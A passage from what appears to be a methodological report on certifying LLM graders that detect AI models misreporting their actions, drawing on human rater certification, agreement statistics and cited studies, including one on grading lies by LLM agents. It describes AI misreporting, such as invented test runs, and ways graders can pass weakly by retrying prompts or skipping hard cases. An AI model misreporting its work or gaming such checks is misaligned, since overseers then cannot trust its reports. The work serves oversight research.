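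Here p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. It equals the human's share of "yes" answers times the grader's share, plus the same product for "no". For the grader that always answers "no", p<sub>e</sub> is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, the same as its observed agreement, so kappa is 0. For the grader that catches half, p<sub>e</sub> is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44.

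The grader that catches every misreport also has a kappa of 0.44, because kappa combines misses and false alarms in one number. Sensitivity and specificity measure them separately, so they show how the two graders differ. If staff review every flagged transcript, they will read 56 from the grader that catches every misreport and find all 20. From the other grader, they will read 20 and find only 10 misreports.

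Kappa also depends on how common the behaviour is. A grader with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a kappa of 0.80 if half the transcripts contain the behaviour, 0.59 if a tenth do, and 0.24 if one in fifty does. A kappa measured on a gold set with extra misreports therefore does not measure agreement in ordinary use, and a pass mark such as 0.6 requires different levels of accuracy on different sets.

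Kappa is uninformative when scores do not vary. For this reason, two items in the study of deaf adults had a kappa of 0, although median exact agreement in the same module was 92.2%. Chojnicka and Pisula report both statistics for the Polish ADOS-2, with mean exact agreement above 92% in every module and mean weighted kappas of at least 0.90 in nearly all of them. Reporting both lets a reader see whether a low kappa comes from poor scoring or from a lack of variation.

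Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) show in *Reliability without Validity* how much the choice of statistic matters for LLM graders. They tested 21 LLMs from nine developers on three public data sets, collecting about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, where the grader picks the better of two answers or calls a tie, exact agreement with human experts was 79% to 85%, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51.

Chance agreement cannot fully explain the gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute it to that. They put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, which would turn exact agreement of 80% to 85% into kappas of 0.70 to 0.78. Their exact agreement excludes comparisons that the humans called a tie, so much of the remaining gap probably comes from how the graders handled ties. A laboratory should calculate both statistics on the same transcripts, or state which transcripts it left out.

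Their results also show that good agreement on one task does not guarantee it on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but ranked twentieth of 21 on JudgeBench, which tests whether answers are objectively correct. Consistency does not guarantee accuracy either. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, but it picked the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though each pair of answers appeared in both orders.

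A grader can also agree with humans for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that predictors blind to the quality being judged reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public data sets. A laboratory can check its gold set for this problem by scoring it with a crude rule, such as flagging every transcript with a long final report. If the rule agrees with the humans nearly as often as the grader does, agreement on that set cannot show that the grader recognises misreporting.

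### Quadratic weighted kappa for ordered codes

Exact agreement and ordinary kappa treat all disagreements alike. On an item with codes 0, 1 and 2, a grader that gives 0 instead of 2 loses no more than one that gives 1 instead of 2. Quadratic weighted kappa gives larger disagreements more weight:

**κ<sub>w</sub> = 1 − (Σ w<sub>ij</sub>O<sub>ij</sub>) / (Σ w<sub>ij</sub>E<sub>ij</sub>), where w<sub>ij</sub> = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²**

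O<sub>ij</sub> is the share of transcripts to which the human gives code *i* and the grader gives code *j*. E<sub>ij</sub> is the share expected by chance, and *k* is the number of codes. With three codes, a disagreement of one point has a weight of 1/4 and a disagreement of two points has a weight of 1.

The choice of statistic can reverse the ranking of two graders. Suppose the human experts give 50 transcripts a 0, 25 a 1 and 25 a 2. One grader scores every 1 as a 2 and gets everything else right. The other gets 90 transcripts right but scores the remaining ten, all 2s, as 0.

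| Grader | Exact agreement | Kappa | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores every 1 as a 2 | 75% | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Scores ten of the 2s as 0 | 90% | 0.83 | 0.69 |

The grader with the higher weighted kappa never uses the middle code. The other grader codes ten reports of invented test runs as honest. The first would be better for finding serious misreports, but it could not measure how often target models exaggerate slightly.

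Weighted kappa can also stay high when a grader is consistently one point too strict, because it penalises small errors lightly. Correlation does not measure severity at all, so two graders can correlate equally well with humans but differ greatly in how strict they are. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grader that always scores 0.3 points below the humans. Its correlation with them is 0.95, but its kappa is 0.45.

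A laboratory should therefore publish the full table of human codes against grader codes. Anyone can calculate these statistics from that table and see which errors the grader makes. The table also shows the weakness of giving credit for any code within one point, as some classroom observation schemes do. On a scale from 0 to 2, a grader that gave every transcript a 1 would get full marks under that rule.

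Some scoring errors change the result more than others because of how the item scores combine. *Investigating Autism-Related Symptoms in Children with Prader-Willi Syndrome* explains that the ADOS-2 algorithm has ten social affect items but only four on restricted and repetitive behaviour, and that a single code of 1 on any of those four raises that domain's severity score to 5 out of 10. A mismatch on one of those four items changes the result far more than a mismatch on gestures, but it lowers the candidate's agreement score no more.

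### How many codes the test needs

A grader's test score is only an estimate of how well it would do on new transcripts. Under the ADOS-2 rule, for example, a candidate needs 12 matches on the 14 algorithm items, and UCSF requires three such sessions in a row when a colleague does the certifying.

If the candidate has the same chance *p* of matching on every item, and the items are independent, the chance of passing one session is:

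**P(pass) = Σ C(14, x) p<sup>x</sup> (1 − p)<sup>14−x</sup>, for x = 12, 13 and 14**

| Long-run agreement | Passes one session | Passes three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.97 | 0.91 |

Requiring raters to pass three sessions in a row keeps out nearly all weak raters, but it also fails 40% of raters who match the trainer on 90% of items. A human who fails can practise and try again later, but a laboratory can retry a grader within minutes by changing its prompt, which makes the test much weaker. If a laboratory tries 50 prompts with a true agreement of 75%, each has a 2.2% chance of passing three sessions in a row, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.022)<sup>50</sup>, or about 67%. The chance is lower if the prompts tend to make the same errors, but the laboratory cannot assume they will. It should choose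 the prompt using other transcripts and use the gold set only once.

A larger test separates good graders from weak ones more reliably. The laboratory can require the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, and not just the observed score, to exceed the pass mark. The Wilson interval is a good choice because it behaves well for percentages near 0 or 100. Its lower end exceeds a mark p<sub>0</sub> when:

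**p<sub>o</sub> > p<sub>0</sub> + 1.96 √( p<sub>0</sub>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>) / n )**

For a pass mark of 80% and 100 codes, the right-hand side is 0.8 + 1.96 × 0.04, or 87.8%. A grader therefore needs 88 matches, which give a lower bound of 80.2%. With 87 matches the bound is 79.0%.

| Independent codes | Matches needed | Observed agreement needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 50 | 46 | 92% |
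| 100 | 88 | 88% |
| 200 | 172 | 86% |
| 400 | 336 | 84% |

On the 100-code test, a grader with a true agreement of 75% passes about one time in a thousand, and one with 90% passes about 80% of the time. With 200 codes, the 90% grader passes about 97% of the time. The larger test also limits the risk from repeated attempts. If 50 weak prompts were tried on it, the chance of at least one passing would be about 5%.

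The same calculation applies to sensitivity, but only transcripts that contain the behaviour count. In the set of 200 with 20 misreports, a grader would have to catch all 20 to show a sensitivity above 80%. This is the main statistical reason to add misreports to the gold set.

These figures assume independent codes, and codes from the same transcript are not independent. A grader that loses track of a long log will probably get several items wrong at once. A standard approximation for the effective number of codes is:

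**n<sub>eff</sub> = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)**

Here *m* is the number of codes per transcript and *r* is the correlation between errors within a transcript. Suppose the laboratory takes ten codes from each of ten transcripts, and *r* is 0.2. The effective number is 100 / 2.8, or about 36, and the grader would need 94 matches out of 100 to pass. Taking one code from each of 100 transcripts would provide much more evidence. Scoring the same transcripts several times adds even less, because it measures the grader's consistency without adding transcripts to the sample.

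If the laboratory calculates an interval by resampling its data, it should resample whole transcripts for the same reason. It should also report each important item separately, because 100 codes spread over ten items provide only ten codes for each.

### Pass marks based on human agreement

A fixed pass mark of 80% can be too strict or too lenient. If trained scorers match each other's codes on 78% of transcripts, most would fail. If they match on 97%, a grader at 88% would pass despite making many more errors than they do. Several research groups have therefore proposed pass marks that depend on how well humans agree.

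Han and colleagues compared 54 LLMs with human experts who judged whether an answer matched a reference answer. They used 1,994 items, each with three human scores. The experts had to qualify too, by reaching 80% accuracy in a pilot of 350 tasks. An LLM first needs a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. The researchers then calculate its average kappa with the three humans and compare this with the kappas between the humans:

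**z = (κ<sub>LLM</sub> − μ<sub>human</sub>) / σ<sub>human</sub>**

An LLM counts as "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if z is above 1. Of the 54 LLMs, 36 passed the correlation test. Of those 36, 27 also passed the kappa test, including four that were super-consistent.

A serious weakness of this rule is that the pass mark falls as the kappas between human scorers become more spread out, even if their average stays the same. Three humans form only three pairs, so σ<sub>human</sub> is a standard deviation of three numbers, however many items they score. If the three kappas are 0.82, 0.80 and 0.78, a grader needs about 0.78 to pass. If they are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, it needs only about 0.72. A laboratory could therefore help its grader pass by including one poor scorer on the human panel.

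Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the grader with one human at a time. They set one scorer aside and check, on each transcript, whether the grader or that scorer agrees better with the remaining scorers. A draw counts for both. The grader beats that scorer if a statistical test supports:

**ρ<sub>grader</sub> > ρ<sub>human</sub> − ε**

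Each ρ is the share of transcripts on which that rater does at least as well as the other. The researchers repeat the comparison for every scorer, correct for the number of tests, and pass the grader if it beats at least half the scorers. They recommend at least three scorers and 50 to 100 transcripts.

The allowance ε reflects the money and time that an LLM saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, because experts cost the most and tend to be more reliable. This suits a researcher deciding whether to pay for more labels, but it is a poor basis for certification. With an ε of 0.2 and enough transcripts, a grader could do worse than an expert on 25% of transcripts, better on 10%, and still count as beating that expert.

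They tried six LLMs on ten data sets, with tasks from sentiment analysis to scoring images of skin lesions. On nine of the sets, at least one LLM passed with some prompting method. But the test can pass a grader that mostly gives the most common score, which is the same problem as with the grader that always answers "no". When human experts rated the factual consistency of summaries, 89% of the majority scores were 5. Mistral 7B passed on factual consistency because it also gave mostly 5s, although its correlation with the humans across the whole data set was only 0.12.

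Calderon and colleagues propose weighting each item by the inverse of how common its majority score is. In the set with 20 misreports among 200 transcripts, each misreport would get a weight of 10 and each honest transcript a weight of 1.1, so the two groups would count equally. A laboratory that uses this test for a rare behaviour should always apply the weights.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor that Calderon helped to develop, measures agreement within the whole panel. It repeatedly draws three human scores for each item and replaces one with the LLM's. The LLM passes if the mixed panel's agreement is not meaningfully lower than the human panel's. The test measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but works with any number of raters. By default, disagreement (1 − alpha) may rise by at most 10%, so alpha may fall by 0.03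 if the human alpha is 0.70, but by only 0.01 if it is 0.90. Unlike Calderon's ε, this allowance shrinks as the humans become more reliable, as a certificate requires.

In simulations, where the researchers knew which LLMs were better than the humans, those LLMs passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. LLMs that were worse than the humans passed less than 5% of the time. One real data set, of labelled photographs, also had known answers. On it, eight of the nine combinations of LLM and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

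Across 20 data sets, LLMs passed in 71 of 201 cases with a standard prompt. When Omar and colleagues counted an LLM as passing if any of up to five prompting methods passed, the number rose to 95. Some of that increase may come from better prompts, but trying several on the same items also gives weak graders more chances to pass.

The method has two limits as a pass mark for certification. It tests whether an LLM can serve as one of three scorers, while a certified grader will usually score alone. The pass mark also depends on how well the humans agree, so the test becomes easy to pass when they barely agree. In the simulations, an LLM that answered at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2, but a laboratory should require much better agreement before it calls human scores a gold standard.

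### Comparing the grader and the humans fairly

Researchers often compare how closely a grader agrees with the panel's combined score to how closely individual humans agree with each other. This favours the grader, because taking the median of several scores reduces the effect of individual mistakes. Almost any competent rater will therefore agree more closely with the median than with a single person.

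He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, measure the size of this effect. They calculate three gaps using Krippendorff's alpha, and in each a positive number means the humans did better:

- **Raw gap:** agreement among the humans, minus the grader's agreement with the panel's median.
- **Matched gap:** a held-out human's agreement with the median of the other humans, minus the grader's agreement with the panel's median. Every human takes a turn as the held-out scorer.
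- **Pairwise gap:** average agreement between two humans, minus average agreement between the grader and one human.

They applied these to three software tasks: 1,163 code summaries with three human ratings each, 400 descriptions of code changes with six ratings each, and 124 pieces of code that nine people rated for readability. For each task, they first used the grader that the original study had found best.

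| Task and quality | Grader | Humans with each other | Grader with panel | Held-out human with panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | Mistral Large | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Whether a description explains why the code changed | GPT-4 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Whether a description covers what changed | GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Content of summaries of Java code | GPT-4-turbo | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

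In the first two rows, the grader looks better than the humans in the raw comparison but worse in the matched one, although the matched readability gap of 0.12 is not statistically significant. The pairwise gap for explaining why the code changed also slightly favours the humans, at 0.04 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.07).

Looking only at disputed items creates another distortion. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo beat the matched human baseline by 0.43 on summaries whose content all three humans had rated differently. The study then put a human in the grader's place and used the other two humans to pick out the disputed summaries. That human appeared to win by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python code. People will always look unreliable on items chosen because they disagreed, so any rater whose scores weren't used to choose the items looks good by comparison. A laboratory that reports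 disputed transcripts separately should not present a grader's lead on them as evidence that it scores better than humans.

Newer models did not consistently do better. He et al. also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and over all items each fell significantly below the matched human baseline on every quality. On readability they scored 0.17 to 0.19, against a baseline of 0.40. Two systems that combine several LLM judgements scored 0.46 and 0.52 on readability, not significantly different from the human baseline, but they did poorly on other tasks. One, SE-Jury, had an alpha of −0.04 on whether descriptions explain why code changed.

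The matched gap is the best starting point for certification because it tests the grader almost as the laboratory would test a human candidate. It is still slightly unfair, because it compares the grader with the median of all the human scorers but each human with the median of the others. The laboratory can correct this by also leaving out that human's codes when it tests the grader. This requires at least four scorers, since with three the median would come from only two people and be hardly smoother than one person's score.

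The laboratory also has to choose a margin, meaning how far below the humans a grader may fall, because the matched gap alone does not determine it. A smaller margin requires more transcripts. Suppose the grader and a held-out scorer are equally good, and on 15% of transcripts exactly one of them matches the panel. To have an 80% chance of showing, with a 95% interval, that the grader is worse by less than the margin, the laboratory needs about 120 transcripts if the margin is 10 percentage points and about 470 if it is 5.

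A laboratory that has only one expert whose scores it trusts cannot build a panel of equals. Calderon and colleagues suggest comparing both the grader and several less expert humans with that expert. This is closest to the ADOS-2 arrangement, where the trainer's codes are the standard. The comparison shows whether using the grader is better than hiring ordinary scorers, but not whether another expert would have agreed with the first.

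### Recommended requirements for each type of item

A grader should meet both a fixed minimum and a mark based on human agreement. The fixed minimum prevents a careless panel from making the test easy, and the human comparison prevents a grader from passing at 88% when trained people reach 97%. If the laboratory's own scorers cannot meet the fixed minimum on an item, the laboratory should rewrite or drop the item rather than lower the minimum.

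| Type of item | Main statistic | Suggested requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour present or absent | Sensitivity and specificity | Lower bounds above 80% and 95% |
| Ordered codes, such as 0, 1 and 2 | Exact agreement | Lower bound above 80%, with few two-point errors |
| Count, such as the number of mistakes | Share of counts within a tolerance, and average difference | Tolerance and largest acceptable average difference set in advance |
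| Transcripts with more than one reasonable code | Share of scorers and of grader runs that accept each code | Separate report, outside the exact agreement score |

For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the laboratory should test sensitivity and specificity separately and report kappa only as a supplement. To show a sensitivity above 80%, the grader must flag at least 88 of 100 transcripts that contain the behaviour. Specificity needs a higher mark when the behaviour is rare, because most transcripts won't contain it and even a small error rate will produce many false alarms. To show a specificity above 95%, the grader must clear at least 197 of 200 transcripts that don't contain the behaviour. These marks are starting points, and a laboratory that looks for a dangerous behaviour and can review many flagged transcripts might require higher sensitivity and accept more false alarms.

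Exact agreement suits ordered codes when researchers will compare the codes themselves between laboratories, as they do with the ADOS-2. It should be paired with a limit on two-point errors, because exact agreement counts scoring an invented test run as honest the same as a one-point error. At most three two-point errors in 200 transcripts would show that their rate is below 5%. Quadratic weighted kappa is worth reporting, but it should not replace exact agreement as the pass mark, because a grader can score 0.86 on it without ever using the middle code. Weighted kappa can be the main statistic if researchers only need to rank target models and the same grader scores all of them.

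Requiring identical counts makes little sense when a transcript contains dozens of mistakes. A tolerance of one mistake in ten might be reasonable, but the laboratory must choose it before it sees the grader's results. The average signed difference between the grader's counts and the human scorers' shows whether the grader counts too many mistakes or too few.

A grader should have to pass separately on any item that decides the final verdict, for the same reason that ADOS-2 candidates must reach 80% agreement on the algorithm items alone.

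## Training the grader and giving it the test

Once a laboratory has a gold set and a pass mark, it has to prepare a grader for the test. ADOS-2 trainees prepare with a manual, practice tapes and feedback from trainers, and each has a rough counterpart for a language model.

| Examiner training | Counterpart for a grader |
|---|---|
| Manual with scoring rules | Rubric in the prompt |
| Practice tapes with a trainer's codes | Transcripts with human codes, included in the prompt as examples |
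| Feedback on the trainee's own codes | Corrections to the prompt, after the laboratory compares the grader's codes with human ones |
| Long practice | Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on scored transcripts |

Rubrics, examples and corrections are text in the prompt, so they leave the model unchanged and it has to process them again for every transcript. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Researchers have tried all four methods on LLMs that score people or texts, with very uneven results.

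### Rewriting the rubric

Human scorers often apply rules that nobody wrote down. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, tried to recover such rules from data sets that contain scores but no reasons. A reasoning model, an LLM that writes out its steps before answering, scored each text 16 times, and they kept the first run that matched the human score. An LLM then turned the reasoning from these runs into a more detailed rubric. For example, the original rubric for the complexity of short stories gave a 2 to a story that was "somewhat simple with few elaborate elements". The new rubric adds that the elements are underdeveloped, fragmented or disconnected, and lists steps for the scorer to follow.

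Four LLMs from different developers scored texts with both rubrics on eight qualities, such as the fluency of news summaries and the correctness of chatbot answers. Their average agreement with humans improved but remained weak, rising from 0.316 to 0.361 on Kendall's tau, a rank correlation on which 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order.

The LLMs also agreed more with each other on seven of the eight qualities. On the eighth, how engaging a story is, agreement among the LLMs fell from 0.883 to 0.810 (intraclass correlation), while their agreement with humans rose from 0.303 to 0.380. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the old rubric had led the LLMs to share a bias. A laboratory therefore should not treat agreement among graders as a sign that its rubric works.

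The best kind of revision depended on what the original rubric lacked. Step-by-step instructions helped more with grading the correctness of chatbot answers, and fuller descriptions of each score helped more with grading the factual consistency of news summaries.

A weakness of the method is that a matching score is little evidence that the model reasoned as the human did. A model that picked among three codes at random would match the human at least once in 16 tries 99.8% of the time. A laboratory that trains its own scorers can get better information by asking them why they chose each code. It can then add those reasons to the rubric, as long as they come from practice transcripts and not from the gold set.

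### Adding scored examples

*Do Clinician-Scored Examples Help LLMs Code ADOS-2 from Hour-Long Transcripts?* tests whether examples teach an LLM the clinicians' scale. The researchers had Qwen3.8-27B, running on their own computers, score Module 3 sessions from 48 children. The LLM read automatic transcripts, so the study covers only eight items that depend on speech, such as conversation and rapport. The researchers registered their hypotheses and pass criteria in advance. They used eight children's sessions only to check the output format and tested the LLM on the other 40.

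In the main test of examples, the LLM first extracted evidence about each child from the transcript. It then scored that evidence with three other children as examples, one for each code from 0 to 2, whose evidence was shown with their clinicians' scores. As a control, the researchers repeated the test after changing every example's score from 0 to 1, 1 to 2 or 2 to 0. If the examples teach the clinicians' scale, these wrong scores should lower agreement.

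| What the LLM received | Mean quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Rubric and full transcript | 0.30 |
| Rubric and extracted evidence | 0.22 |
| Rubric, extracted evidence and three examples with correct scores | 0.25 |
| Rubric, extracted evidence and three examples with wrong scores | 0.23 |

Agreement was nearly the same with wrong scores as with correct ones. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had a kappa of 0.26 with both. The researchers also had the LLM judge only whether a child showed more or fewer difficulties than each example, then worked out the code from the examples' scores. This method had a kappa of 0.22.

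Replacing the examples' correct scores with wrong ones changed 34% of the LLM's codes, although some of that may be ordinary variation between runs. With the wrong scores, 45 incorrect codes became correct and 38 correct codes became incorrect, so the correct scores showed no advantage. If a laboratory adds examples and its grader's codes change, that alone doesn't show that the grader learned anything useful. The laboratory should run the same wrong-label control on its development transcripts, and leave the examples out if correctly scored ones do no better than wrongly scored ones.

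With 40 children, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit from correct scores only if they raised kappa by roughly 0.14 or more, judging by its reported margin of error. A smaller benefit is possible, but the examples clearly did not bring the LLM's scores close to the clinicians'. Each child had only one set of clinician scores, so no one knows how well two clinicians would have agreed on these sessions.

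### Correcting a grader that overuses the middle code

Many of the LLM's errors in the ADOS-2 study came from giving most children the same score on an item. With the full transcript, it gave 37 of 40 children a 1 for the quality of their social responses. It also gave 31 of the 40 a 1 for stereotyped language, although clinicians had given 31 of the 40 a 0.

The LLM's probabilities for each code were more informative than its final choice. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 to the codes 0, 1 and 2, it will choose 1, but its expected score is 0.9. Another child may also get a 1 but have an expected score of 1.3. Within each item, these expected scores had an average rank correlation of 0.54 with the clinicians' scores, compared with 0.36 for the codes the LLM generated.

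The researchers then applied batch calibration, which uses a model's probabilities across a batch to correct for its general tendency to assign certain codes. Kappa rose from 0.30 to 0.46. They added this analysis after seeing the main results and used the same 40 children, so it is exploratory. With calibration fitted on 47 children, DeepSeek reached only 0.38, not significantly better than the original 0.30.

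Batch calibration also makes a transcript's score depend on the other transcripts in its batch, which is a problem when grading AI behaviour. If a target model misreports its actions in most of its transcripts, the correction could treat the many 2s as grader bias and lower them, hiding the behaviour the laboratory wants to measure. A laboratory that uses such a correction should estimate it on development transcripts and keep it fixed afterwards.

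The researchers in the study also wrote short descriptions of clear cases, on which the LLM reached a kappa of 0.90 with the same prompt. A laboratory that tested only clear cases could therefore have certified an LLM that did poorly on real sessions. Extracting evidence before scoring also lost information. On the five items that concern the whole session, the LLM scored 0.37 with the full transcript and 0.21 with extracts, while the difference was small on the three items tied to particular activities. A laboratory whose grader reads summaries of long logs needs to compare it with one that reads the full logs.

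### Giving feedback on practice scores

*I code or AI code* trained GPT-5 much as it had trained its human raters. GPT-5 first received the manual for the Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS), which rates ten dimensions of teaching from 1 to 7 and groups them into three domains. It then went through four training cycles. In each, it received two transcripts with human scores and notes, scored two new ones, and then received the human scores and notes for those. Afterwards it scored the remaining 71 classroom observations.

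The grader's weighted kappa with the human scores was 0.681, which meets the usual standard for the instrument. But its correlations with those scores were only 0.41 for emotional support, 0.20 for instructional support and 0.12 for classroom organisation.

Both results can be true because they measure different things. The kappa combines all ten dimensions, and their averages differ greatly. Human raters gave an average of 2.4 for concept development but almost 7 for negative climate, where a high score means little negativity. A rater who knows only that teachers usually score low on one dimension and high on the other will agree with the humans on much of the variation in scores. The correlations show whether GPT-5 could tell classrooms apart within a domain, which it mostly could not.

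The published averages and standard deviations show how large this effect is. With quadratic weights, weighted kappa can be written as:

**κ<sub>w</sub> = 2 cov(h, g) / (var(h) + var(g) + (h̄ − ḡ)²)**

Here *h* and *g* are the human and LLM scores, h̄ and ḡ are their averages, cov is covariance, and var is variance. Applying this formula to all ten dimensions together gives the first three rows of the table.

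| Rater | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Gives every classroom the same ten scores: the human averages, rounded | About 0.81 |
| Has GPT-5's averages and spread, but no correlation with humans within any dimension | About 0.58 |
| Has GPT-5's averages, spread and reported correlations | About 0.65 |
| GPT-5, as reported | 0.681 |

So a rater who never watched a lesson could score higher than GPT-5 did. The human raters' kappas may be inflated in the same way if they were also calculated across dimensions. Calculating kappa separately for each item avoids this inflation.

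GPT-5 also scored emotional support more harshly than the humans did, by 0.8 points on average. For negative climate, humans gave the top score to 63 of the 71 observations, while GPT-5 gave most of them a 6. Some of the disagreement may be because the humans watched videos and GPT-5 read transcripts. The researchers did not compare GPT-5 with a version that had skipped the training cycles, so the effect of the feedback is unknown.

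### Fine-tuning on human scores

Honarmand, Azizian and colleagues got a clearer improvement in *Fine-tuning a multimodal large language model for clinician-grade autism behavioral scoring* (2026). They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro on 400 short home videos of children, in which clinicians had scored 30 behaviours. They used another 96 videos to choose among ten saved versions of the model, then tested the chosen version on 99 more. No child appeared in more than one set.

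The average weighted kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.56. Agreement improved on 27 of the 28 behaviours that could be compared, including joint attention and imitation, and fell on the other, nodding and shaking the head.

The fine-tuned model also became better at recognising autism, although the researchers had trained it only on the behaviours. It identified 31 of 49 autistic children, up from 16, while false alarms rose from 6 to 10 among 50 other children. A separate statistical model that combined the behaviour scores did better, with an F1 score of 0.77 against 0.69 for the LLM's own classification. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases found, and 1 is perfect.) This supports the ADOS-2 practice of scoring items first and then using a fixed rule to reach the classification, which a grader of AI behaviour could also follow.

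Honarmand and colleagues call the result "clinician-grade", but 0.56 is below the 0.60 they describe as the conventional threshold for substantial agreement. They compare the LLM with one set of clinician scores per video, so the study does not show how well two clinicians would agree on the same videos.

Their kappa also leaves out any behaviour that either the clinician or the LLM marked as unobservable. Before fine-tuning, the LLM left 14.3% of the items in the validation videos unscored even though a clinician had scored them. Fine-tuning reduced this to between 3% and 6%. The researchers tracked these unscored items separately. This is essential for certification, because a grader could otherwise raise its kappa by leaving hard cases unscored.

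### Why fine-tuning may work when examples do not

The most likely explanation is the amount of information provided. The ADOS-2 prompt included scored examples from three children for each item, while the home-video study trained on 400 videos with up to 30 scores per video. Three examples show the LLM one case of each code but little about where one code ends and the next begins.

Finding those boundaries seems to account for much of the possible improvement. In the ADOS-2 study, the researchers got a kappa of 0.50 by using the clinicians' scores for the other 47 children to set new cut-offs for each item. In the home-video study, during the first three passes through the training data, kappa on the validation videos rose from 0.28 to 0.46 and the LLM stopped refusing excessively. The next 18 passes added only 0.08. This suggests the model first learned how clinicians use the scale, then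 improved more slowly at recognising the behaviours.

If that is right, a laboratory with a few dozen scored development transcripts might get much of the benefit by adjusting cut-offs, without fine-tuning. The evidence is indirect, because the two studies used different models and materials, and neither compared fine-tuning with the use of examples on the same cases.

Fine-tuning on scores alone does not always help. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a small reasoning model on human scores and the reconstructed reasoning behind them, and Kendall's tau rose from 0.197 to 0.281. Training on the scores alone lowered tau slightly, to 0.191. The model normally reasons before it answers, so training it to give only a score may have removed a step it needed. Even with the reasoning, its agreement on how engaging stories are fell from 0.275 to 0.048. A laboratory therefore has to check every item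 after fine-tuning, including those the grader used to score well.

Fine-tuning needs a control too. The laboratory can fine-tune a second copy of the model on the same transcripts with the human codes shuffled among them, so that each code is as common as before but no longer matches the behaviour. Any improvement in this copy comes from learning the format and which codes are common. Only the additional improvement in the copy trained on the unshuffled codes shows that it learned to recognise the behaviour.

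The small test sets limit conclusions about individual items or groups. In the home-video study, the fine-tuned model identified 63% of autistic children, with a 95% interval from 49% to 76%. That is enough to show an improvement over the original model, but the fine-tuned model could still miss anywhere from a quarter to half of autistic children. In the classroom study, the correlation of 0.12 for classroom organisation has a 95% interval of about −0.11 to 0.35, even if all 71 observations count as independent. Samples of this size can show whether a training method is promising, but they are too small to certify the resulting model.

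### The test procedure

A laboratory should test the finished grader on transcripts not used in training, whatever training method it chooses. Psychologists who use LLMs to code text have begun to work this way. Pimentel and Meyer (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Coders in Psychological Assessment*, propose a validation framework and apply it to scoring for the Rorschach inkblot test. In *Validating the use of large language models for psychological text classification*, researchers developed prompts for GPT-4o on 500 of the 1,500 human-coded texts for each task and tested the final prompts on the other 1,000.

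For a grader of AI behaviour, the procedure could be:

1. Divide the transcripts into a development set and a gold set. Transcripts that come from the same task, or that are altered versions of each other, belong in the same set, just as each child belonged to only one set in the home-video study.
2. Do all the training on the development set. This includes writing the rubric, choosing examples, fine-tuning, setting cut-offs and choosing between models.
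3. Freeze the grader and record every part of it: the exact model version, the prompt with its examples, the sampling temperature (which controls randomness), the amount of reasoning allowed, and any rule that converts the output into a code. Write down the pass mark and the planned analysis at the same time.
4. Give the transcripts to the grader without their gold-standard scores. File names and the order of the transcripts must not reveal the scores either. One person should run the grader, and another, who holds the scores, should compare the results.
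5. Run the grader several times on each transcript, in a fresh session each time, and use the rule chosen in advance to decide which code counts.
6. Calculate the result once, and publish it whether or not the grader passes.

The rule in step 5 should match how the laboratory will use the grader. If it will normally run the grader once per transcript, only the first run should count towards the pass mark, and the others should show how stable the codes are. If it will take a majority vote over five runs, it should test the majority vote. On a yes/no item, a grader that is right 85% of the time would be right 97% of the time by majority vote if its errors were independent from run to run. Graders tend to repeat their errors on the same transcript, so the gain is usually smaller.

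The laboratory also needs a rule for unusable output, such as a refusal or a malformed answer. In the ADOS-2 study, the researchers replaced unusable output with the most common score among the other children. That is reasonable when comparing methods, but on a rare behaviour it would give the grader credit for a correct "no" whenever it failed to answer. For certification, unusable output should count as a mismatch if the human scorers gave a code.

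If the grader fails, the laboratory can return to the development set, but it needs new gold-standard transcripts for the next test. Repeated attempts on the old ones could let a weak grader pass by luck. The published record should list every model and prompt tested, including those that failed.

### An existing test with a pass mark

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a procedure close to this one, for a grader that detects lies by LLM agents. Two people independently labelled 60 items without seeing any grader's output, then settled their disagreements. The researchers used half of the items for development. The other half came from experimental conditions they had not used in development, and the two people labelled these items only after the grading prompt was final.

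To pass, a grader needed a kappa of at least 0.70 on both halves, and the human consensus could reject at most 15% of the lies it flagged. Each candidate graded every item three times. Only GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed. GPT-5.1 had a kappa of 0.799 on the development half and 0.831 on the other, and it labelled only one item inconsistently across its three runs.

The main weakness is that the test is small. With 30 items, a grader needs 29 matches before the lower end of a 95% interval exceeds 80% agreement. Selecting the best of several candidates on the same items also slightly inflates the winner's result. The design is still sound, and a laboratory could use it with a larger gold set.

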